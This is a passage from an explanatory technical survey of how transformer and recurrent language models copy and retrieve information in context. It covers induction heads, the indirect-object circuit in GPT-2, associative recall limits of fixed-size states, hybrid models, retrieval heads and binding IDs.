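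Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The mixing gives a single head the information that normally requires a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. So one-layer models had failed to develop it because their keys lacked information about the preceding token.

The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, each of which removed a single head. In small models without MLPs, these indicated that induction heads supply almost all the in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues consider the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism, because in-context learning could also come from interactions between heads and MLPs. They did no ablations on their full-scale models and had as few as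 15 training snapshots for them, so the fact that two changes fall in the same window is weaker evidence of a link. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational.

### Copying by meaning

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head but also did more than copy text literally. One attended from a word in a French or German sentence to the word that should come next in the English version. This head scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, probably because later layers have to process its output before it becomes a word in the right language.

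Another such head handled a small classification task. The text consisted of lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, often skipping lines that shared a word but had a different label. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is the same as in literal copying, except that the queries and keys contain more abstract features. They could not trace the circuit in a model of this size.

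*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models partly separate the two kinds of copying. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads attend to the end of a word made of several tokens and copy the word as a unit. Token heads are necessary for copying nonsense, and concept heads matter for tasks such as translating single words. When the researchers disabled the token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The concept heads were evidently still working, but they carry something closer to a word's meaning than to its spelling.

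A model needs the token route to repeat the string "7Q K4 M9", because the string has no meaning it could use instead. It could repeat an ordinary sentence using a mixture of both routes, so success on sentences is weaker evidence that it can copy exactly.

### Induction and few-shot learning

Much of the dispute over induction heads and in-context learning arises because researchers use "in-context learning" in two ways. Olsson and colleagues use it to mean better predictions later in a text. Other researchers usually mean few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model does the next one. Repeated names and phrases can account for much of the improvement in later predictions, but many few-shot tasks require something other than copying. If the prompt is "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", literal copying cannot produce the answer "small" because the word isn't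 in the prompt.

A rival explanation involves function-vector heads. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2024) averaged the outputs of certain heads over prompts demonstrating the same task, such as giving antonyms. Adding the result to the residual stream made a model do the task on a prompt without examples. These heads therefore carry information about which task to do.

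In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. They found that few-shot performance depended primarily on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had started as induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads may therefore help a model develop function-vector heads, which would fit the timing in the 2022 study even if induction is not the main few-shot mechanism in a finished model.

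Some evidence does support a role for induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, cite an ablation study in which removing a small fraction of the strongest induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. But the same head can score highly on both the induction and function-vector measures, so the ablation might also have removed some function-vector heads.

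Sabry and Belz tested whether more induction makes a model a better few-shot learner. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, and other models on the same text with short synthetic snippets mixed in. In one version of the mixed data, the snippets repeated 20 random tokens in the same order. In another, they repeated the tokens backwards, and a third version included both kinds. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

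The snippets reliably increased induction activity but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. On standard benchmarks, the best 1-billion-parameter model trained with snippets averaged 24.3, compared with 24.2 for natural text alone. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the best model of that size was trained on natural text alone. These models are small and their scores are low, so the benchmarks could easily miss a modest benefit.

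The models differed more clearly under ablation. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets produced more redundant induction activity, which the models depended on less. A high induction score is therefore a poor guide to a head's importance, even when training has specifically raised that score.

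The backward snippets had almost no effect on the heads. Scores for copying in reverse stayed near zero at every size, although the models had been given many examples of it.

### How many components do the copying

Even plain copying often depends on more components than the few heads with the highest scores. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested models on 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better they predicted the copy than the original. In one model, five induction heads accounted for 60.8% of this gain. Much of the rest came from a larger group of components that the researchers had identified from the weights. Most of these components had little effect when removed alone. The researchers repeated the ablation on six models, from GPT-2 small to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

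*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes how easy it is to miss part of the circuit. In Pythia 410M, which has 384 heads, removing a first selection of heads reduced copying accuracy by 43%, and removing a second reduced it by 77%. Accuracy fell to zero only when the ablation covered all 11 heads that scored highly for induction. One of the heads mostly attended to the first token, like an attention sink, yet removing it alone halved accuracy. However, the model's accuracy was only 3.7% before any ablation.

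### Learning to match and copy

Natural text makes it hard to study why training produces induction heads, since a model can often predict the next word from memory. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task that rules this out. The context is a series of random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$, which play the role of tokens. One of them, at a random position $t_0$, is related to the query at the end, and the model must return a transformed version of the vector after it:

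$$e = C\, e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\, e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

Here $e$ is the query, $v$ is the target, $C$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices, and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The vectors are new in every example, so there are no pairs to memorise. The matching vector can be identified only by its correlation with the query.

The loss stayed flat at first, then dropped sharply and levelled off. During the drop, a previous-token head and an induction head formed, with the previous-token head always in an earlier layer. Gonon and colleagues found this pattern in models of 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Some settings delayed the drop or prevented the model from learning the task, but every model that solved it had both heads. Sequence models without attention did substantially worse with a similar budget.

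The heads also worked on different data. Gonon and colleagues froze the internal layers of a trained model and trained only new input and output mappings on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly.

They also studied a simplified attention model mathematically. Under certain conditions, if gradient descent brings the training loss to zero, the weights keep growing in the direction that best separates the right match from the others. The logit margin grows with them, so attention concentrates more and more on a single position. This is one explanation of how a head that starts by averaging over many positions can become one that looks up a single position. However, the task leaves the model with no easier method, and Gonon and colleagues note that induction heads form less reliably on benchmarks that allow shortcuts.

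### A separate module for copying

About 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of training text, already appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, therefore gave models a module that can copy directly. It sits at the end of the network and computes attention weights $\alpha_t(\tau)$ over all earlier positions $\tau$, as an ordinary head does. But it doesn't average value vectors. It uses the weights as probabilities for the tokens at those positions:

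$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda_t)\, p_{\mathrm{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t \sum_{\tau \le t:\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

The first part is the model's usual prediction. If M9 occurs at two earlier positions, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the module gives M9 a probability of 0.9. The number $\lambda_t$ determines how much the module contributes. It is high when the model assigns a high probability to a special copy token and the module puts little weight on a learned sink, which can take the weight when there is nothing suitable to copy. The training data contains no labels for when to copy.

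With this module, the rest of the network formed far fewer induction heads. Godey and Artzi tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on a repeated sequence totaling 128 tokens. They found 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3 in models with the module and 13 to 15 in ordinary ones. They infer that the module takes over copying that ordinary models spread across many heads. The count is based only on attention, so it doesn't show how much the remaining four heads contribute.

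The models with fewer induction heads copied better. When they could attend to the whole context, they predicted the second half of the random sequence almost perfectly at every length tested. At 2,048 tokens, an ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 that uniform guessing would give. It must have been confidently predicting the wrong tokens, even though the sequence was well within its training length.

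Ordinary models copy badly even though attention can express copying simply. Godey and Artzi trace much of the problem to the final matrix, which turns a vector into logits. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so most of the training signal is lost as it passes back through this matrix. In a model with 135 million parameters, the loss was more than 99% of the signal's magnitude. The copy module gives the signal another route because it chooses among positions in the context rather than among all the tokens in the vocabulary.

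Three experiments support this explanation. On a task that only required repeating a single symbol, an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of 512,000, while models with the module solved it at every vocabulary size. Blocking the training signal from the module to the rest of the network removed most of the benefit. The module did not improve models that read single bytes, which had a vocabulary of only 257. The architecture could express the copying in all these cases, so ordinary models did poorly because training failed to find a good solution.

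### Choosing which name to copy

The natural continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Simple induction would instead predict "the", because that word followed the earlier "to". The model has to copy the name that hasn't been repeated, and no earlier passage shows by example which name that is.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task, called indirect object identification, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in more than 99% of such prompts, with an average difference of 3.56. The researchers traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads by replacing the signal from one head to another while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

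The circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add the information that the name is a repeat. A few induction heads add the same information by attending to the token after the first "John", which a previous-token head has marked as coming after that name.

At the final "to", a group of inhibition heads attends to the second "John" and copies this information from there into the residual stream. This changes the queries of the name-mover heads in later layers, so they attend less to "John" and mainly to "Mary", which they copy to the output.

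So the model selects Mary by excluding John. This is query composition again, but here the earlier heads supply information about which position to avoid. The circuit gives the right answer on these prompts without needing to represent that Mary is receiving the drink.

### Backup heads and copy suppression

When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main name movers together, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, even though these heads normally write the answer. Backup heads copied Mary's name in their place.

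The circuit also contains negative name movers, which attend to "Mary", the correct answer, and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains the behaviour of one of these heads. If earlier layers already predict a token, and that token occurs in the context, the head attends to it and reduces its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components may promote "love" because it has just occurred. The head reduces the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

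This would reduce errors from indiscriminate copying on ordinary text, but it would also make some correct copies less certain. McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect in GPT-2 small.

Suppression by a later head also helps to explain why the model recovers so well from ablation. With the name movers disabled, the earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses that prediction less, which partly makes up for the loss. On one narrow task, this accounted for 39% of the recovery.

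### How complete the name-copying circuit is

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations. The circuit's 26 heads, fewer than a fifth of the model's total, kept 87% of the original logit difference. This is a good result for so few heads, but a circuit can match the model's average output and still omit components that the model would use under other conditions.

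The researchers checked for such omissions by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the effects. The effects were similar for most sets of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which they differed considerably, so the circuit was missing some relevant components.

The 87% depends on the method used to measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such scores can change a great deal with choices that may seem minor, such as whether to replace activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and whether to remove whole heads or only the connections between them. They recommend treating a score as a property of both the circuit and the test.

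Another criticism is that "find the repeated name and copy the other one" is too simple a description of what the circuit computes. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, used prompts that repeat Mary's name as well as John's. An algorithm that excludes repeated names should fail on these prompts, because it would exclude both names. GPT-2 small still did well, using the same heads with some additional connections between them, so the heads that Wang and colleagues found are important beyond the original prompts.

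## Finding one item in a long context: associative recall and retrieval heads

In associative recall, the text lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model has to output the value paired with it. For example, a model that reads "c 2 a 5 d 1 b 4 a" should output 5 next, because 5 came after the first "a". This example comes from *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2024). The keys and values here are tokens in the text, not the vectors inside an attention head.

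A transformer can solve associative recall with an induction circuit. The previous-token head marks the 5 as coming after "a", so at the final "a" the induction head attends to the 5 and returns it. The distance between the two occurrences of "a" doesn't matter, and adding more pairs only raises the logit margin that the head needs.

While the model reads the pairs, it has no information about which key will appear again. It doesn't need that information because it stores vectors for every token, but this means its memory grows with the text.

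### What a fixed-size memory can hold

Several alternatives to the transformer avoid this growth. Recurrent neural networks, state-space models such as Mamba, and linear attention all carry a state of fixed size. They update it with each new token and then discard the token. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, describe the whole class with two functions:

$$s_i = u(s_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = r(s_i)$$

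Here $x_i$ is the token, $s_i$ the state and $y_i$ the output. After the model has read the list of pairs, its only information about the list is in the state.

A state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ texts. Suppose the keys are always a, b, c and d, in that order, and each value is a digit from 1 to 5. There are $5^4 = 625$ possible lists, but a 9-bit state has only 512 possible configurations, so at least two lists must leave the model in the same state. Those two lists differ in the value of at least one key. If that key comes next, the model gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong about at least one of them. Ten bits would be enough in principle. In general, a model that can recall any one of $K$ values, each with $V$ possibilities, needs at least $K \log_2 V$ bits of state.

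The argument also covers copying. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a model with a $b$-bit state copies a random string of $L$ tokens perfectly with probability below $2^b / D^L$, where $D$ is the vocabulary size. They consider a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so this state has room for 2,050 tokens. For 2,051 tokens the bound is about 1 in 42,000, and each further token divides it by another 50,000. Natural text is easier to copy because it is predictable, so a model can store it in fewer bits.

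The argument also applies to transformers, but they store more. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model stores 268 million numbers for a 32,000-token text, while a layer of Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, stores 0.55 million for a text of any length.

At 16 bits each, 0.55 million numbers can still store more than 500,000 random tokens by the count above, far more than most texts contain. If such a model fails to recall an item from a few thousand tokens, it isn't because the state has too few bits.

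A likelier reason is interference between the stored items. Like linear attention, Gated DeltaNet stores a pair by adding the product $v_j k_j^\top$ to a matrix $S$, and reads it by multiplying $S$ by a query. Leaving aside the terms that fade or overwrite old entries, reading with the key $k_i$ (of length one) gives

$$S k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j$$

The sum contains a bit of every other value whose key overlaps with $k_i$. To avoid this for arbitrary values, the keys must all be perpendicular. The keys in Olmo Hybrid have 96 dimensions, so one head has room for only 96 perpendicular keys. With more pairs than that, the answers get noisier. In softmax attention, keys can overlap without much harm, because the exponential magnifies small differences in the match score.

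### Copying a long string with two layers

To copy "7Q K4 M9 7Q P2", a model has to match more than one token, because both K4 and P2 follow 7Q. Matching the last two tokens would identify the next one in most such cases, and matching more would do so in nearly all of them.

Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that does this. Each head in the first layer averages over the last few tokens, with a different number of tokens for each head. Together, these averages identify the last $n$ tokens. For example, if one head returns the current token and another returns the average of the current and previous tokens, the two outputs determine both tokens. In the second layer, a head that can attend at any distance finds where the same $n$ tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that followed them.

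This can fail only if the string contains the same $n$ tokens twice. For a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of size $D$, the probability of a repeat is below $L^2 D^{-n}$. With 1,000 random letters, the bound is about 8% for $n = 5$ and about 5 in a million for $n = 8$. The network's width grows only in proportion to $n$ for a given alphabet, so a small increase in width lets the model copy much longer strings.

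The construction proves that a transformer can implement copying. To find out whether models learn it, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 tokens, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. They then trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position. Transformers that used the construction's position scheme copied strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly.

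To check whether this last model matched short sequences, they also planted duplicates in the strings. Duplicates of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy dropped once they reached five. The model evidently used roughly the last five tokens to find its place in the string, as in the construction. This is good evidence about a small model with that position scheme, but it doesn't establish that pretrained models copy in the same way.

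Another experiment separates the difficulty of storing the input from other difficulties. The model had to find a short sequence in a random string and output what came after it. When the sequence to find was given after the string, transformers did well on strings longer than those in training, and the recurrent models did poorly. When it was given first, the recurrent models were perfect at every length, because they only had to keep that sequence in their state until a match appeared, without storing the rest of the string.

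Jelassi and colleagues found similar differences in pretrained models. They gave each model a phone book of invented names and numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. The largest Mamba model also copied passages of web text less accurately than the smallest transformer. When the researchers shuffled the words, that Mamba model's accuracy on 300-token passages fell to zero. This fits the idea that it relied on the text being compressible, but its state may well have had enough bits to store either version.

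Nishikawa and Suzuki dispute that state-space models are so limited. They point out that such models also contain feed-forward layers, and prove that two state-space layers with feed-forward layers around them can copy and do associative recall with a number of parameters that grows only with powers of logarithms. But a model with few parameters can still need a large memory. The filters in their proof span the whole input, so the model must either keep all the tokens or encode them in its state, and the counting argument still applies to that state. The parameter bound for copying also includes the 42nd power of the logarithm of the length, which already exceeds $10^{35}$ for 1,000 tokens.

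The counting argument assumes a finite number of bits, but a real number could in theory encode any amount of text. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on precision. In their task, the model estimates a rule from noisy examples and applies it to an earlier input, which it must find by content. The state-space models they consider need exponentially greater width than softmax attention to do equally well. But state-space models need less memory than attention when the task is to combine inputs at known positions.

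### Recall with several queries

Much of the interest in recall as a test for language models comes from *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023). The main alternatives to attention then included gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on their distance, then multiply the result by another function of the input. These models scored perfectly on the usual synthetic test of associative recall, but when Arora and colleagues trained 17 models on the same text, those with attention predicted it better.

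To find the cause, they separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recall. Each of these completed a pair of words that had already occurred in the text but was rare in the training data, such as "Rice" when "Tim Rice" appears a second time. These tokens made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the difference on average. On them, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

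The synthetic test was too easy to reveal the problem because it had a small vocabulary and only one query, always at the end. Arora and colleagues introduced multi-query associative recall. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model gets the keys A, C, F, E and B and must return 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The distance between a key and its repetition now varies, so a filter that always reads from the same number of places back doesn't help.

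With two layers and a vocabulary of 8,192, attention solved this task at all lengths from 64 to 512 tokens using 64-dimensional vectors. The gated convolutions reached 90% accuracy only when the vectors had at least as many dimensions as the text had tokens.

The researchers then added three attention layers to a simple gated convolution model with about 360 million parameters. In some versions, these layers acted only on selected tokens. The table gives perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of text.

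| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Gated convolution only | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| With attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| With full attention in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Attention at random tokens made the model worse, but attention at repeated tokens removed most of its disadvantage. So the attention layers were mainly making up for poor recall. The convolution models of 2023 are no longer strong competitors, but several developers have since adopted a design like the one in the last row.

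### Hybrid models

A hybrid model has both recurrent and attention layers. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid uses three recurrent layers, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, for every attention layer. Merrill and colleagues argue that a hybrid model can do more than a model with only one kind of layer, because recurrent layers are better than attention layers at following a sequence of updates.

Their example is a task called state-based recall. A program contains a list of bits, say 0, 1, 1, 0, and variables that point to places in the list. If `a` is 2 and `b` is 3, counting from zero, then `bits[a]` is 1. The program then swaps the two variables, so `a` becomes 3 and `bits[a]` becomes 0. The full task has five variables and a long series of swaps. The model has to work out where `a` points at the end and then look up the bit there.

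A recurrent model fails once the list is too long for its state. A transformer of fixed depth fails once there are too many swaps, assuming a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. A hybrid can work out the swaps in its recurrent layers and then use attention to fetch the bit. It can also fetch the bits for all five variables first and then swap them.

Small trained models fit this pattern. The transformer and the hybrid recalled perfectly from lists of every size tested, but the recurrent model became less accurate on large ones. On a long series of swaps, the transformer failed quickly while the other two stayed nearly perfect. Only the hybrid stayed accurate on the combined task.

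The evidence from large models is less direct. Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a similar transformer, on the RULER tests of long-context ability. At 4,000 tokens Olmo 3 led by 95.8 to 92.8. At 64,000 tokens the hybrid led by 76.9 to 70.9, and a different method of extending its context raised its score to 85.0. However, the hybrid's recurrent layers replaced layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the result doesn't show that recurrent layers are better than full attention at recall.

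Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, studied tasks that are hard for pure models for a different reason. In one of them, selective copying, the model must copy an earlier token, and the most recent number in the text gives how far back that token is. The number itself may be far back. A state-space model can easily carry the number forward but needs a large state to keep all the tokens it might have to copy. A transformer whose layers attend to limited windows can reach the number only if the windows together cover the distance to it. In a hybrid, the recurrent layer carries the number forward and attention fetches the token.

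In these experiments, hybrids matched pure models with six times as many parameters on selective copying. But the theoretical limit for transformers on this task concerns computational resources, and it doesn't apply to a transformer that attends to the whole text. If the conjecture holds, though, even full attention couldn't track the swaps in state-based recall.

In trained hybrids, the attention layers seem to do nearly all of the recall. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) disabled attention in two hybrid families, RecurrentGemma and Jamba. Accuracy at retrieving a fact from the context fell to 0%, and better prompts didn't help. When 15% of the attention heads were kept, retrieval remained almost perfect.

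*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) separately tested the two kinds of memory in hybrid models: the recurrent state and the attention layers' stored keys and values. After a model had read a text, the researchers kept one, reset the other, and then gave the model the question. They conclude that the recurrent state does not work as a memory in which the model can look things up. This claim is stronger than saying the state is too small, and it is about what these models have learned. A recurrent model trained without attention would have to use its state for recall because it has no other memory.

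A hybrid may need very few attention heads. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) started from Llama-3.2-1B, a transformer with 512 heads, kept the 20 that mattered most for retrieval and converted the other 492 into state-space heads. Removing any one of 11 of the 20 attention heads reduced retrieval accuracy below 70%, while only 5 of the 492 state-space heads had the same effect. This difference is partly due to how the 20 heads were chosen.

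### Retrieval heads

Pretrained transformers also seem to concentrate retrieval in a few heads. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day.

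As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if two conditions hold. The head's largest attention weight must be on a token in the needle, and that token must be the one the model is outputting. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

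Across models from four families, only about 3 to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and between 45 and 73% scored zero. A few heads were active on every test, including 12 in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, while others copied only certain phrases or worked only in some contexts. Further training changed the scores little, and the correlation between a base model's scores and those of versions derived from it was above 0.8.

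To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers masked them, starting with the highest-scoring ones. With about 50 heads masked, roughly 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking the same number of random heads did much less damage. At first the models left out parts of the answer, such as the park. As the researchers masked more heads, the models gave fluent but invented answers, such as going to the beach. Masking retrieval heads also reduced scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, so the heads are useful outside the test that identified them.

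The masking experiment is fairly strong evidence that these heads are necessary for copying out the needle. The retrieval score is weaker evidence of what each head contributes. Once the model has written "eat a", an ordinary induction head can find the same words in the needle and attend to "sandwich". That head would get a high retrieval score even if it played no part in connecting the question with the needle.

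A fixed list of retrieval heads is also only an approximation. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identified the heads that were copying as the model generated each token of the answer, masked them and had the model generate that token again. This did more harm than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list, so heads with modest average scores can be essential for particular tokens.

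### Heads that the copying score misses

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) criticize the strict definition of copying because it excludes heads that help a model find a passage and then paraphrase it or reason from it. They also cite evidence that heads chosen by copying score transfer poorly from one domain to another.

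Their alternative measures how much attention a head pays to the relevant passages while the model is reading the question. If $q$ is the question and $D^*$ the set of relevant documents, the score is

$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{u \in d} A_h^{t \to u}$$

where $A_h^{t \to u}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ in the question to token $u$ in the document. If the tokens of the question put 30% of their attention on the right documents on average, the head scores 0.3. The answer plays no part in the score, so the model can word it in any way. The researchers chose their heads with just 70 examples from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories.

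In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 heads ranked in the top 32, about 3% of the total, on both measures. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the heads with the highest copying scores did much less damage. This is surprising because the needle test had been used to select the copying heads and not the query-focused ones. The two scores may identify different stages of the task, with the query-focused heads locating the needle as the model reads the question so that the copying heads can then copy it.

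The query-focused heads can also be used for search. Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by the attention they received from 16 of these heads. On LongMemEval, the ten highest-ranked passages contained 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3% for a similar method that uses all the heads. Including the other heads evidently made the ranking worse.

Which heads are masked matters in other languages too. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) masked heads in Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on exam questions in five languages. Masking either ordinary retrieval heads or random heads lowered its average score from 36.6 to 33.3, while masking a group the researchers call retrieval-transition heads lowered it to 25.1. Exam questions usually don't require a model to find anything in a long text, so it's not surprising that masking ordinary retrieval heads did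 no more damage than masking random ones.

### Training a model to retrieve better

If retrieval heads matter so much, training a model to use them better might help. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tried this with a method called RetMask. They identify the retrieval heads by the copying score and make a second version of the model with those heads masked. Both versions answer the same user requests. The researchers then train the original to prefer its own answers to the masked version's, using direct preference optimisation, a standard method of learning from pairs of better and worse answers. No person or other model has to judge the answers.

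Training on these pairs might help even if the masked heads had nothing to do with retrieval, so Ma and Okazaki repeated the procedure with the same number of other heads. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Test | No extra training | Other heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 46.40 | 47.19 | 48.68 |
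| Synthetic recall | 95.13 | 96.69 | 95.44 |
| Writing with citations | 3.09 | 3.45 | 5.25 |
| Ranking passages | 13.73 | 11.38 | 18.16 |
| Summarising | 27.81 | 34.62 | 33.45 |

About a third of the average gain also appeared when other heads were masked instead of the retrieval heads. The improvement in summaries therefore probably has little to do with retrieval. The gains in citing and ranking seem specific to the retrieval heads, although the citation score is still very low. Synthetic recall was already near its maximum, so it could not improve much. The user requests in the training data averaged only 64 tokens, so the model must have applied what it learned to far longer texts.

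Results on other models were weaker. Qwen3-8B improved from 44.73 to 45.62 at the same length, but masking random heads gave a slightly higher score, 45.86. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between models to how concentrated retrieval is. In Llama-3.1, a small set of heads has most of the high copying scores, so masking them produces clearly worse answers for the model to learn from. In Qwen3, the scores are spread over more heads.

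## Linking names to attributes: how models answer who has what

A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" should answer "Ann". This is harder than the associative recall in the previous section, because the answer comes before the key. An induction head would match the second "pie" with the first and return the full stop that followed it.

The model also can't find "Ann" by looking for a position marked "pie", because "pie" comes later and the causal mask keeps later words from affecting the vector at "Ann". A circuit much like the induction circuit can answer the reverse question, "What does Ann love?", because "pie" comes after "Ann".

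An early head can copy "Ann" to the position of "pie". A later head can then match the two occurrences of "pie" and fetch "Ann" from the first one, so two layers of attention can implement the task. But pretrained models mostly seem to use a less direct method, copying a label or a pointer and using it to find the name. Researchers call this problem binding, because the model has to represent that Ann goes with pie and Pete with jam.

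### Binding IDs

In one of the first detailed accounts, Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model gives each pair a label, called a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both the name and the country:

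$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

$e$ is the name, $a$ is the country and $k$ is the pair's number. The $f$ terms represent the content and the $b$ terms the label. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose label matches Bob's.

If this is right, the country's vector should contain everything the model needs about that country. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model by replacing the activations at the first country with those from another text and keeping the other positions fixed. If the other text had Italy in that place, the model should now put Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. The results fitted this prediction.

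They then swapped only the labels. They averaged over 500 samples to get the difference between the second pair's label and the first's, then added this difference to one vector and subtracted it from the other. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

| Labels swapped | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
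| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Between both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the labels of either the countries or the names reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them, because the labels matched again. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model used the labels, at least for two pairs.

The labels also worked across tasks, though less well. With three pairs, the model scored 88% when Feng and Steinhardt replaced its labels with estimates from the same task, 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with labels from a task about short biographies, where guessing would give 33%. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, but on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

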